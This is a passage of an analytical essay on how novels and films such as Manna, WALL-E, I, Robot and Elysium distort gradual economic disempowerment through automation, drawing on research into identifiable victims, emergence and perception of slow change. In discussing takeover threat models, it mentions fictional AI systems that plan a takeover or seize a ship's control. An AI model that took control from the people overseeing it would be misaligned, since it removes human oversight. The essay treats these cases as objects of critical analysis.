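Vonnegut seems to have noticed the gap, because he adds a second strand in which a foreign ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, tours the country with a State Department official. They visit the home of Edgar Hagstrohm, whom Vonnegut describes as statistically average in nearly every respect. Hagstrohm's wife is washing clothes by hand because her machine has broken, and she is glad to have something to do. Vonnegut is joking about how hard it is to write about averages, since the average man turns out to have an unhappy affair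 and a family like nobody else's. But readers meet Hagstrohm only through an outsider's guided tour, which soon moves on.

Vonnegut is just as wry about his hero's importance, putting Paul at the center of the plot but giving him almost no effect on it. A secret society of rebels wants Paul as its leader because his father was famous and his name will draw followers. Its members drug him, tell him that his wishes don't matter, and send out a manifesto in his name that someone else wrote.

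In both books, the author can show in detail only what his focal character could reach, and has to put the rest of the economy into lectures, tours and background. This distortion is narrower than pretending that one person can beat the machines, and neither book supports the idea that a human protagonist forces a writer to do that. Novels told from the margins or over several generations differ in which parts of the economy they show in detail and which they leave to explanation.

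### The identifiable victim effect

One explanation for the convention comes from research on charity. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people give generously to save a particular person but little to prevent deaths that exist only as statistics. Psychologists later named this the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein noted in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997) that many people believed in the effect but nobody had tested its possible causes.

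Testing whether people give more to a known victim is difficult because a known victim usually comes with a name, a face and a history, and donors may respond to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed the details. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could give some of it to others who had lost theirs. They knew the recipient only as a number, which the experimenters either had already drawn or were about to draw. People gave more when the number had already been drawn. In a field experiment, a letter asking for money to house a needy family said either that the charity had selected the family or that it would select one. Nobody learned which family it was, but the letter saying the family had been selected raised more.

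In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. Those who read about Rokia donated $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures $1.17.

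Half of the participants had read a short note explaining that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims, so the note made people less generous to Rokia but no more generous to the others. In a third study, with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 when shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when shown the statistics alone, and $1.43 when shown both. A novelist could conclude that it is better to leave the numbers out.

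One weakness of the design is that the two letters differed in length, wording and pictures as well as in whether they identified a victim. Small and colleagues attribute the result to sympathy, but in the first study the participants who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures. In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) narrowed the claim. In their experiments, identifying the victim raised contributions when there was only one, but identifying the members of a group made essentially no difference.

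Later studies have mostly found the effect to be small or absent. FORRT's online catalog of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and marks it as failed. The original study reported a partial eta squared of 0.06, meaning that the kind of victim accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in giving once other factors were set aside. Maier and colleagues found 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis (2016) pooled 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) found no difference between appeals that featured one victim and appeals that featured many, though they acknowledge that their materials or participants may have differed from those in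 earlier work.

Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports on a review of the whole field by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. The review lists the identifiable victim effect among the findings that failed to replicate, both in field experiments and in a study that a journal had accepted before the results were known. A related technique did replicate. In unit asking, fundraisers first ask donors to consider helping one person, then ask how much they would give to help a larger number.

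In several experiments, *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) found that a picture or description of one child made people feel more without making them willing to donate more. In one case, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer moved people more than a description of a hospital's work, but they offered less after reading it. If these findings are right, novelists still have good reason to follow one person, since readers come to novels partly to feel something, but there is much less support for the claim that focusing on one person changes what people do. The experiments used one-page appeals and did not test whether readers of a novel need a protagonist, and the best evidence for that convention is that so many novels have one.

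### Whether story elements explain anything

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that following one person's life is the best way to understand a gradual loss. Brain's version numbers show, as a falling line on a chart does not, how an employee comes to accept each new demand, because every step is small and none seems worth quitting over.

Some philosophers doubt that such a reader has learned anything about causes. *Narrative Understanding* (Prescott-Couch, 2024) sets out their case. David Velleman argues that a story leaves its audience with a settled feeling about events, which they mistake for knowing why the events happened. Alexander Rosenberg goes further, holding that real scientific explanations never take the form of stories. Other complaints are that stories rarely state their causal claims openly or weigh them against alternatives, and that they concentrate on what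 individuals intend when the better explanation may lie in the constraints on everybody. The last complaint applies most directly to a machine-driven economy.

Prescott-Couch rejects the usual reply that stories supply something other than causes, such as the meaning of events or a sense of what an experience is like. He argues that a philosopher can state and defend a claim about meaning directly, and that readers seldom share a character's experience because they know too much. His example is *Doing the Best I Can*, a study of poor fathers in American cities by the sociologists Kathryn Edin and Timothy Nelson. The men are overjoyed to learn that their girlfriends are pregnant, but the reader feels sad, knowing that many of them will leave. *Manna* has the same problem. Jake announces a robotic takeover in his first sentence, so the reader recognizes every software update as a step toward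 it. People living through a gradual exclusion would have no such warning, and their failure to recognize it is much of what makes it dangerous.

Prescott-Couch argues that stories can help people use explanations they already know but may be unable to apply, for instance to work out what would have happened if one of the causes had been different. He compares a story to a reverse phone book, which contains the same information as an ordinary one but lets you look up a name from a number. A reader who has imagined tenants and landlords in detail may be quicker to judge how a new eviction rule would affect a child's schooling than someone who has studied only a statistical model. He adds that stories can teach people to respond to events with fitting feelings, including the hopelessness that may come from understanding how inequality reproduces itself.

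Prescott-Couch's main example is *Evicted* (2016), in which the sociologist Matthew Desmond follows several landlords and tenants in Milwaukee. Tenants who fear eviction don't dare demand repairs. Those who are evicted lose their belongings, take whatever housing is available, and move their children to new schools. No single household shows all of this, but the interwoven stories let the reader see different people run into the same constraints. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that stories can't depict structure, though Prescott-Couch grants that causal models are arguably better for stating causes precisely.

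The defense applies only partly to novels. *Manna* does give a reader some of the skill he describes. Someone who has read the second chapter could reason that if a law stopped companies from sharing performance records, fired workers would find jobs again, but wages would stay low as long as so many people were out of work. However, Desmond drew his mechanisms from tenants he had met and complemented the book with statistical research on eviction, whereas Brain invented his. A reader can therefore become fluent in a mechanism that doesn't exist without feeling any difference. Whether such software would hold wages at the legal minimum depends on facts such as how many employers compete for the same workers, and in a novel the author decides those facts.

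## Why stories need someone to blame

The dangers in most plots would not count as structural risks under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a hero needs an opponent whose defeat makes a difference. An emergent process such as Critch's production web has no such opponent, so a writer who wanted to dramatize it would have to choose someone to blame.

### Abbott on natural selection

The literary theorist H. Porter Abbott argues that emergent processes resist storytelling altogether. His main example is natural selection. Animals differ, their young inherit some of the differences, and the traits of animals that leave more young become more common. Suppose that 1 percent of a population has some trait, that its carriers leave 101 young for every 100 that other animals leave, and that each young animal takes after one parent. Half the population will have the trait after about 460 generations.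 No animal does any selecting, and an observer would not see any one day as the turning point.

Raipola's *Unnarratable Matter* retells the case with Abbott's example of the dolphin. *Ambulocetus*, an early relative of whales and dolphins, lived about 50 million years ago and could both walk and swim. A writer could tell the life of one *Ambulocetus*, which is born, goes hungry, escapes predators, mates and dies. Or the writer could tell how the species turned into a series of others and finally into the dolphin. In the second version the hero is a species, and all it does is "evolve into" the next one. But nobody can tell as a story how millions of animal lives add up to the change in the species, because each animal contributes only a little, partly by chance. Abbott calls such a process unnarratable.

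People who explain natural selection tend to describe it as if an agent were at work, and even the word "selection" suggests that somebody selects. Walsh (2011), in *The Force of Fictions*, notes that Darwin and Richard Dawkins both wrote at times as if nature or the gene had purposes, though only as a figure of speech. Freestone (2024), in *Evolution Isn’t Teleological, Writing About it Is*, attributes this to grammar as well as storytelling, since a subject with an active verb sounds as if it meant to do something. Freestone's best example is Alexander Rosenberg, a philosopher who denies that real scientific explanations take the form of stories. Rosenberg wrote "environmental filtration" to avoid the hint of a chooser in "natural selection", and tried to describe an ant colony without phrases such as "in order to", though he admitted that he did not entirely succeed.

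Walsh adds that an account of change with no agents in it may not feel like an explanation. Someone who hears that jobs disappeared through "competitive pressure" may suspect, sometimes rightly, that the speaker is dodging the question.

Part of Abbott's claim is true by definition. According to Raipola, Abbott defines emergence as complex causation that people cannot readily put into narrative form. If someone wrote a good story that explained such a process, Abbott could reply that the process was not emergent in his sense. So the definition cannot show whether automation can be told as a story.

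Other theorists are less pessimistic. McAllister's *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative* contrasts Abbott with David Herman, who agrees that narrative best suits events on a human scale but thinks writers can use it to depict larger processes. In *Limits of Narrative Science*, Newman (2022) expects that new forms will make it possible to narrate some of what cannot be narrated now. Newman's example is a set of scientific diagrams of flowers and pollinators evolving together, in which the characters are statistical values. The economic equivalent would be a novel with wage rates as its characters, which might be accurate but would have trouble attracting buyers.

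### The narrative of centralized control

Abbott thinks that people faced with an emergent process usually fall back on what he calls the narrative of centralized control, which assumes that collective behavior "must be under the control of some guiding entity" separate from the crowd. People used to explain a flock of birds by supposing that one bird led it. Abbott suggests that such stories comfort people, especially in times of stress, because a world that someone controls is easier to understand.

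Scientists make the same mistake. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* (Scherr 2016) describes research on a slime mold whose cells live separately until food runs out, then gather and act as one organism. No special cells give the signal to gather, but biologists had assumed that "pacemaker" cells did. Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the mold in the late 1960s, recalled that this assumption felt so natural that the question she had started with "simply disappeared".

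Scherr's main case is Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), in which the company InGen fills an island with cloned dinosaurs. InGen makes every animal female and sterile so that only its geneticists can produce more. But its scientists filled gaps in the dinosaur DNA with DNA from other animals, including frogs. Some frogs can change sex when all the animals around them are the same sex, and some of the dinosaurs do the same and begin to breed. This takes the combination of the frog DNA, the animals that carry it and an island full of females, rather than any single dinosaur or gene, and InGen supplied all three in its effort to keep control.

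Scherr reads Crichton as trying to discredit InGen's narrative of centralized control. Crichton titles a run of chapters "Control" as the company loses control of the park. The mathematician Ian Malcolm complains that people imagine events as beads on a string, and a fractal drawing printed at intervals grows more complicated as the park fails.

The plot is more conventional than Malcolm's lectures. Scherr cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who liked the book but thought its ending inconsistent with its message, because the likeable characters survive a series of dangers that should have killed them all. The park's owner, John Hammond, falls down a hill and is eaten by a pack of small dinosaurs, from the first species that bred without his permission. Crichton also includes a saboteur, the programmer Dennis Nedry, who switches off the security systems to steal embryos. The dinosaurs had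 been breeding unnoticed for some time, partly because the program that counted them stopped at the expected number, but readers experience the collapse as one night's disaster caused by a thief. Crichton had set out to write about systems that nobody controls and still needed a thief and a guilty owner, so other novelists will probably find it hard to do without them.

### A thousand managers

Economists have long described markets as systems without a controller. Axtell treats Friedrich Hayek's idea of spontaneous order, the order that arises in a market without a planner, as a forerunner of the modern study of complex systems.

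Suppose a thousand equal firms serve the same customers. Each firm has a worker who earns $50,000 a year and spends $40,000 evenly across the thousand firms, or $40 at each. A machine can do her job for $15,000 a year. Assume that a worker who loses her job finds no other and stops spending, that the machine's makers buy nothing from these firms, and that a firm's other costs stay the same when its sales fall. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes.

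| | The other 999 firms keep their workers | The other 999 firms replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$39,960 |
| This firm replaces its worker | +$34,960 | −$5,000 |

Replacing the worker is worth $34,960 to the firm whatever the others do, so all thousand managers do it. A thousand people lose their jobs, and every firm ends up $5,000 a year worse off than if no manager had replaced anyone. No manager wanted this, and one who foresaw it would still have had no reason to act differently alone. These assumptions are pessimistic, since many displaced workers find other jobs. If even a quarter of the lost spending came back, the firms would gain overall, though the displaced workers might not.

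A screenwriter could write a scene about any one of these managers, but it would be dull because the decision is reasonable. A film about all the layoffs together needs someone who chose them. One tycoon could own all thousand firms and despise his workers, the managers could agree on the layoffs at a secret meeting, or a computer that runs every firm could decide that it no longer needs people. *I, Robot* (2004) uses two of these plots in turn. The detective suspects the head of a robot company, finds him dead, and discovers that the company's central computer planned the takeover.

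Each version implies a remedy, such as arresting the tycoon, exposing the meeting or unplugging the computer. In the example, none of these would help, because whoever ran the firms next would face the same table. The screenwriter's change is wrong about both who was in the room and what would fix the problem, and the second error matters more.

### The autopilot in *WALL-E*

Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) comes closer than most films to depicting comfortable economic exclusion. A corporation called Buy n Large has taken over nearly everything, buried the Earth in garbage and evacuated people on luxury starships for a five-year cruise that has lasted seven hundred. Aboard the *Axiom*, robots do all the work while the passengers ride in hovering chairs and watch screens. They are still customers in a way, and when blue is advertised as the new red, every passenger's suit turns blue. But the ship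 would run the same way without their labor or agreement.

Director Andrew Stanton shows the slow part in a few shots. Portraits in the captain's quarters depict the ship's successive commanders, each fatter than the last, and in each one the autopilot, a robot shaped like a ship's wheel, appears a little closer behind the captain's shoulder. The current captain, McCrea, has only the morning announcements left to do. He oversleeps, so he turns the ship's artificial sun back to morning and reads them anyway. When a passenger named Mary loses her screen, she looks around and says she didn't know the ship had a pool, though nobody had hidden it from her. These shots are probably as good a portrait of gradual disempowerment as mainstream film has produced, and none of them has a villain.

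The plot, however, needs someone to blame. When a plant turns up, proving that Earth can support life again, the autopilot tries to get rid of it. McCrea finds a centuries-old recording in which Buy n Large's chief executive, Shelby Forthright, says the cleanup has failed and orders the autopilots to take control and never return to Earth. Within a few minutes, the passengers' condition, which had seemed to grow out of seven centuries of convenience, becomes the result of one executive's order and the machine that obeyed it. McCrea struggles out of his chair, stands and switches the autopilot from automatic to manual, and the ship goes home.

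The autopilot in WALL-E isn't rogue in the usual sense, since it does exactly what its owner told it to do, and the heroes are machines too. But when Captain McCrea turns it off, he doesn't fix the decline shown in the captains' portraits. Forthright's order explains why the ship stayed in space, but not why passengers stopped walking over seven hundred years or why the captains let their duties shrink to a speech. The other robots still prepare the food and run the ship, and McCrea knows so little about Earth that he had to ask the computer what dirt is. Stanton leaves the hard part, in which people learn to do things for themselves again, to pictures under the closing credits.

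A viewer could fairly blame a corporation for the passengers' condition. Buy n Large sold the chairs, and Forthright's order kept people away from Earth, the one place where they might have needed to walk. But blaming the company leaves out the customers who preferred sitting down, and any rival that would have sold them chairs if Buy n Large had not.

### Moving triangles

People who aren't screenwriters also tend to see characters behind events. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a silent film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman kept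 almost entirely to geometry, but called the large triangle "he" near the end. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow.

In their main experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other women to see the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully, a villain or something similar. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. Eleven attributed the fight solely to the large triangle's character. Even viewers who thought the smaller shapes had provoked it nearly always described it as a bully, which Heider and Simmel attributed to the way it keeps hitting the small triangle after the small one has stopped moving.

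This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because viewers who are asked what kind of person a triangle is have to invent a person. The first experiment, whose instructions did not mention people, is better evidence that viewers do this spontaneously. When Heider and Simmel ran the film backward for 44 more viewers, all but two again described human actions, but the stories varied much more. One viewer saw a man imprisoned by Fate, and another saw parents quarreling over a child. So people seem to find characters in movements of this kind very easily, while their agreement on who is to blame depends on what the filmmakers show. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a later review, describes clips of 13 to 23 seconds in which moving shapes convey stories with no conflict, so viewers don't seem to need a villain to see characters.

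Three shapes chasing one another through a door are also very different from a labor market, which nobody can watch. A closer test would show people a crowd of dots that each follow a simple rule, and ask whether one of them is in charge. Resnick (2004), in *New styles of thinking for the era of organic networks*, reports something similar from education. He calls the tendency to assume a controller where none exists the "centralised mindset". Resnick developed StarLogo, a programming tool that let high-school students give rules to thousands of simulated creatures and see what patterns emerged. His account is based on watching students work on their projects, so it can't show how common the tendency is. He thinks people can begin to move beyond it by building such systems themselves.

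### Whether "no villain" excuses the powerful

A story with no villain may be convenient for people who would otherwise be blamed. Owners decide what to invest in, executives decide whom to lay off, and legislatures decide how heavily to tax wages and profits. If a consultant advises a thousand firms to cut staff and then describes the result as an emergent process, the laid-off workers have reason to be suspicious.

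Historians have made this complaint about climate change, another large effect of many small actions. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, as Raipola summarizes them, object to the usual account in which "humanity" altered the planet. They argue that the richest part of humanity did most of it, and that a story with the whole species as its hero or culprit hides that inequality. Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz add historical evidence suggesting that businesses and governments often adopted destructive technologies knowing that they could do harm, which makes the account without villains a poor description of the past.

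The objection weakens Abbott's analogy. Nobody could have voted to stop dolphins from evolving, and slime mold cells can't learn what they do collectively. Managers and legislators can learn what their decisions add up to and change them, so an economy can be emergent and still leave some people with a choice.

Raipola replies that the critics may exaggerate how much the outcome depends on human intentions, and quotes Slavoj Žižek's remark that "we like to be guilty" for environmental threats, because if we are guilty then we are also in charge. Villains are comforting for the same reason, since someone who caused a disaster could presumably have prevented it. But an explanation's appeal doesn't show whether it is true. People who profit from a process may also like hearing that nobody caused it.

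A better reply separates who caused the total number of layoffs from who could have changed it. In the example of the thousand firms, no manager could have saved the jobs by refusing to replace workers. A legislature could have, by taxing each replacement $35,000 a year, because replacing a worker gains a firm only $34,960. It might be better, though, to let the firms replace workers and share the savings, since the machine does the same work for less than a third of the cost. Explaining the layoffs by competition therefore protects the powerful only if people consider no one but the managers. It excuses the managers from having caused the total, but it makes the legislators more responsible, along with any firm that lobbied them to do nothing.

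The reply works only where someone has the power to set rules for everyone. Where countries compete for automated firms, as in Critch's story about the banks, a legislature may have no more choice than the managers do. A story without a villain would then be accurate, and the situation would be worse than one with a villain.

Researchers could test whether a real decline in jobs came from a diffuse process or from a few responsible people. If companies whose chief executive died or resigned unexpectedly kept automating at the same pace as others, those executives mattered little. Researchers could also compare countries that have different laws on the same technology but are otherwise similar. If translators kept their jobs where the law protected them and lost them elsewhere, lawmakers had a real choice.

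It can take written records to reveal a conspiracy. In 2010 the US Department of Justice settled a case against six technology companies that had agreed not to cold-call one another's employees with job offers. The companies included Apple, Google and Pixar, which had released *WALL-E* two years earlier. An engineer who never got a call would have seen only an ordinary labor market. Investigators could show otherwise because executives had written to one another about the agreements. Someone who assumed that impersonal forces always set wages would not have looked for the emails.

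The number of firms also matters. In the example, a firm that made half of all sales would still replace a worker, because it would save $35,000 and lose $20,000. Two firms of that size could agree to keep their workers, if competition law allowed it, but a thousand small firms would struggle to do so. A few companies develop the most capable AI models, while many more decide whether to use them. It may therefore be reasonable to hold a handful of named executives responsible for how fast the models improve, and governments mainly responsible for what happens to the jobs.

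## Why stories need a turning point

A plot with a hero and a villain also needs a turning point, an event that changes or decides the outcome of their conflict. The slow exclusion that Christiano and Kulveit et al. describe may contain no such event, so a writer who dramatizes it has to invent one or begin the story where the slow part ends.

### From Aristotle's reversal to the screenwriter's climax

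In the *Poetics*, Aristotle defined reversal, or *peripeteia*, as a change by which the action "veers round to its opposite". In Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex*, a messenger tries to relieve Oedipus of his fears about his mother, but has the opposite effect when he reveals who Oedipus is. Aristotle thought events moved an audience most when they came as a surprise and yet followed from what had happened before. He did not think every play needed a reversal, since a character's fortune changes without one in what he called a simple plot, but he considered complex plots better for tragedy.

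Aristotle's rules about length and unity make it hard to tell a story about slow change. He wanted a plot short enough to remember, and compared an overlong one to an animal a thousand miles long, which nobody could see whole. He also held that an incident "whose presence or absence makes no visible difference" does not belong in a plot. A single layoff in a forty-year decline is such an incident, so a playwright who applied the rule to each layoff in turn would cut them all, and the decline would disappear from the play.

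In the nineteenth century, the German playwright Gustav Freytag divided a play into five parts and put the climax in the middle. Screenwriters have moved it to the end. *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification* (Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata, 2019) describes a scheme with five turning points that many screenwriters use. An opportunity comes about 10 percent of the way through, and a change of plans at about 25 percent sets the hero's goal. At the point of no return, which in theory falls halfway, the hero commits fully. A major setback follows, and the climax resolves the main story.

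To build a dataset, annotators marked the five turning points in plot summaries of 99 films. Two of them worked separately on the same five films and chose the same sentence for 16 of the 25 points (64 percent), far more than chance would produce in summaries averaging about 35 sentences. *Screenplay Summarization Using Latent Narrative Structure* (2020) gives the work too much credit by saying it demonstrated that such events exist in films. Papalampidi and colleagues assumed from their pilot study onward that every film had all five, and their dataset contains exactly five for each, so an annotator would have marked a climax even in a film without one.

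There is better evidence that audiences like reversals. Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, analyzed nearly 30,000 films, television episodes, novels and fundraising pitches. For the films, they scored how positive the subtitles were, minute by minute, and counted the points where the trend switched between rising and falling. The average film had about 14. Films with more and larger reversals had higher IMDb ratings, and their estimates imply a gap of roughly 1.4 stars between the films with the most reversals and those with the fewest. Novels with more reversals had more downloads. The studies are correlational, and the number and size of reversals by themselves account for only about 2 percent of the variation in film ratings.

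A reversal in this sense can be a kiss or a quarrel. A film about a woman who gradually runs out of work could have fourteen of them while the economy around her declines smoothly, so a writer can include reversals without making society change overnight. The writer does need a sudden change when the hero's goal concerns the whole society, such as freeing it from the machines, because the climax then has to decide what happens to everyone.

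### How slow change becomes backstory

Oedipus killed his father and married his mother years before Sophocles' play begins, and the play covers the day he finds out. Writers still summarize the slow years in a prologue or a conversation and open the plot close to the turning point. *Ruptures as Imagined and Theorized* describes the "hero's journey", a template that the mythologist Joseph Campbell drew from hundreds of myths and that many makers of blockbusters follow on purpose. The journey begins when the hero leaves routine life. A writer who uses this template treats routine as the state before anything happens, and will have trouble with a story in which the routine itself slowly changes.

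Neill Blomkamp's film *Elysium* (2013) is an extreme example. It opens with a few lines of text explaining that by the late twenty-first century Earth was diseased, polluted and overpopulated, and that the richest people left. The film is set in 2154, so those lines cover half a century or more. Most of the remaining hour and three-quarters covers about five days. Viewers understand that the film compresses time, but they see almost nothing of how the rich stopped needing anyone else's consent.

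### Slow violence

The literary scholar Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) is the best-known account of why gradual harm makes poor drama. According to Per Esben Myren-Svelstad's summary of the book, HVL's *Rob Nixon*, Nixon built on Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, which is harm caused by inequalities of power rather than by any single person. Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, across years and places, so people seldom regard it as violence. Nixon's examples include climate change, oil spills and the chemicals that linger after wars.

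Nixon explains the poor fit in Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*. Radiation and poisons do their damage inside cells, where it can't be filmed, and the damage has no clear end, so the story has no closure. News organizations that want quick, striking stories ignore it. By the time people fall ill, the public has forgotten the cause. In a 2011 interview with Social Text, Nixon added that companies can count on the public forgetting, because dumping toxic waste does not look like "real" violence and they expect never to pay for it.

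Nixon admires writers and filmmakers who get around the difficulty. In the documentary *Gasland*, Josh Fox films homeowners near gas wells setting fire to the water from their kitchen taps. Nixon calls this a brilliant move because it gives years of contamination one memorable image. But state regulators in Colorado had concluded that the methane in two of the water wells in the film had nothing to do with oil and gas production, though they traced some of the gas in a third to drilling. Fox's image condensed the harm into a single moment, but it also gave viewers a partly wrong account of the cause. The Kenyan activist Wangari Maathai used an analogy instead. She wrote that rain and wind carry away thousands of tons of Kenya's topsoil, and that a country losing its land to an invading army would mobilize everything it had. To make the loss feel urgent, she had to compare it to an invasion,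 which has an enemy and a date.

Economic exclusion could resemble slow violence. There might be no particular day when a newspaper would report it. Nobody could say which missing jobs were due to a particular machine, just as nobody can say for certain which deaths in Bhopal today are due to the gas that leaked from the Union Carbide factory in 1984. In both cases, the people who lose the most may also lose the means to make others listen.

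The analogy fails because the harms differ. Pollution injures bodies, and doctors can count the injuries even when they cannot say who caused each one. Exclusion may come with rising incomes, as in the illustration where wages doubled while labor's share of income collapsed. A woman who is richer than her parents but whom no employer needs has no injury to show a court, and she may not want a remedy. Whether she has lost anything important depends on how much bargaining power and influence matter apart from what they buy, and reasonable people disagree about that. Calling her situation "violence" would settle the disagreement by definition.

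The order of events can differ too. The Bhopal leak took one night and its slow effects came afterward, so a writer can open with the disaster and follow its consequences. Nixon told Social Text that the processes he studies begin in catastrophic actions. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, the slow change comes first and any catastrophe comes last, so a faithful story would have to hold an audience through years in which little seemed wrong.

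### The border and the reboot in *Elysium*

In Neill Blomkamp's film Elysium, the rich live on a ring-shaped space station with lawns, robot servants and medical beds that cure any illness within moments. The poor live on Earth and can see the station in the sky. Blomkamp turns an economic relationship into a physical place that people can point at, fly to and break into, so viewers always know who is excluded.

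Max, the hero of Elysium, works on a production line for Armadyne, the company that builds the robots that police Los Angeles. Early in the film, one of these robots breaks his arm when he makes a joke, and his parole officer is also a machine. When a door jams on a chamber that irradiates the robots, the foreman tells Max to climb in and free it or lose his job to someone else. Max climbs in, the door closes, and he receives a dose that will kill him in five days. He knew the order was dangerous and obeyed it anyway, which shows viewers what it means to have no bargaining power. But Armadyne still needs people on the line. It can easily replace one worker with another, though it has not replaced all of them with machines.

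Max needs a medical bed, so he agrees to steal data for a smuggler named Spider. The data turns out to be a program that can restart the station's central computer. Elysium's defense secretary, Delacourt, had commissioned it from Armadyne's chief executive so that she could make herself president. Spider realizes that he can use it to change who counts as a citizen. At the climax he registers everybody on Earth as a citizen, and running the program kills Max. Robots that have come to arrest Spider do not arrest him, because he is now a citizen, and ships full of medical beds leave for Earth within minutes.

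The ending of *Elysium* is more consistent than it may look. Machines enforce a rule that keeps people off Elysium, so changing that rule can let them in. The medical ships were evidently ready to launch all along, which means the shortage of medicine on Earth was deliberate. The film is coherent as a story about closed borders and rationed health care, which is how Blomkamp has talked about it.

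The ending of *Elysium* works less well as a picture of a machine-driven economy. Spider's edit does not change who owns Armadyne or how many unemployed people are waiting outside the factory. The foreman could give the same order the next morning, though the worker who obeyed it would now be a citizen with access to very good medical care. The medical ships don't reduce pollution either. Blomkamp ends the film before these problems come up, and since Max's death completes the story, few viewers will notice that they are left out.

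*Elysium* therefore distorts how the loss could be reversed as well as how fast it happens. If people lost their place through one event, it seems that another could restore it, such as a reboot or the switch that turns off the autopilot in *WALL-E*. Someone who thinks this way will look for a single remedy. They may also expect a warning, like the one Jake gives at the start of *Manna*, and assume there will be time to act once it comes.

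A slow process can pass a point of no return without warning. Suppose workers can win a protective law only while a strike could stop at least 30 percent of the country's output. They can stop 60 percent today, and machines reduce that share by 5 percent of its current value each year.

| Year | Output a strike could stop | Drop during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 46.4% | 2.4 points |
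| 13 | 30.8% | 1.6 points |
| 14 | 29.3% | 1.5 points |

Year 14 decides the outcome, but nothing noticeable happens that year, and workers lose about twice as much leverage in year 1. Politics has no threshold this sharp, so the example shows only that an event can be decisive without being dramatic. A screenwriter who needed a climax would have no reason to choose year 14.

### Experiments on noticing gradual change

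Research on the climate suggests that people notice slow changes less readily than sudden ones. A film that leaves out the slow part of a change can therefore mislead viewers, who may often be unable to supply it from their own lives.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared local temperatures with the averages for 1981 to 1990. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts at first, but after about five years of similar temperatures, people stopped remarking on them. Moore and colleagues estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent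 of those years counting most.

They also checked whether people had got used to the conditions by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures worsened the mood of these posts even after five to ten years of exposure, so people were still suffering from the temperatures after they had stopped talking about them. The results for heat are less certain than those for cold, because hot weather had a clear effect only in humid places. Posts are also an imperfect guide to what people notice. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* adds that suicide rates and emergency department visits likewise suggest that people have not adapted to rising temperatures.

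A short memory can hide a large change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. The middle of that period is five years back, so every year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the temperature has risen by 4°C. Real weather also varies from year to year. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to 40 simulations of a future with high emissions, 26 percent of years were cooler than people would expect.

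If workers judged the economy the way people judge the weather, the fall in the US labor share since 1970 would never have looked to them like more than about one percentage point. Nobody has shown that they do. People keep few personal records of the weather, but they keep pay slips and can ask their parents what a house used to cost.

People can also see a break where there is only a trend. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 766 Americans a graph of winters from 1939 to 2019 in a fictional town with a lake. Some saw the average temperature each winter, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen. Liu and colleagues matched the graphs so that the trends were equally strong. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, and people who saw the temperatures rated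 it at 6.6. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen any temperatures. Nature Human Behaviour published the research in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues asked 392 people whether the data they saw contained a changepoint. None of the data did, because the computer had generated every graph with a steady rate of change, but 73 percent of the people who saw the lake data said yes, as did 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a changepoint also rated the effect of climate change higher, at 7.65 against 6.7. In a third experiment, which used records from five real lakes, ratings were again higher for the yes-or-no data, at 7.76 against 6.71.

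Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model that estimates the most likely date of a sudden change. Temperatures vary a great deal from winter to winter, so a small shift can pass for ordinary variation. But a lake either freezes or does not, so when ice-free winters start to cluster near the end of the record, a jump in their frequency fits the data well. The model tends to find jumps in yes-or-no data about gradual change, and people might see them for the same reason.

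The 73 percent figure may overstate how many people saw a turning point. Liu and colleagues defined a changepoint as any point that deviated markedly from the typical pattern, so a participant could reasonably have said yes because of one odd winter. Losing a frozen lake may also upset people more than a warmer average does. An extra experiment with more neutral labels suggested that emotion explained part of the difference when the trend was weak but not when it was clear. Participants also saw eighty years of data at once, whereas people live through change year by year.

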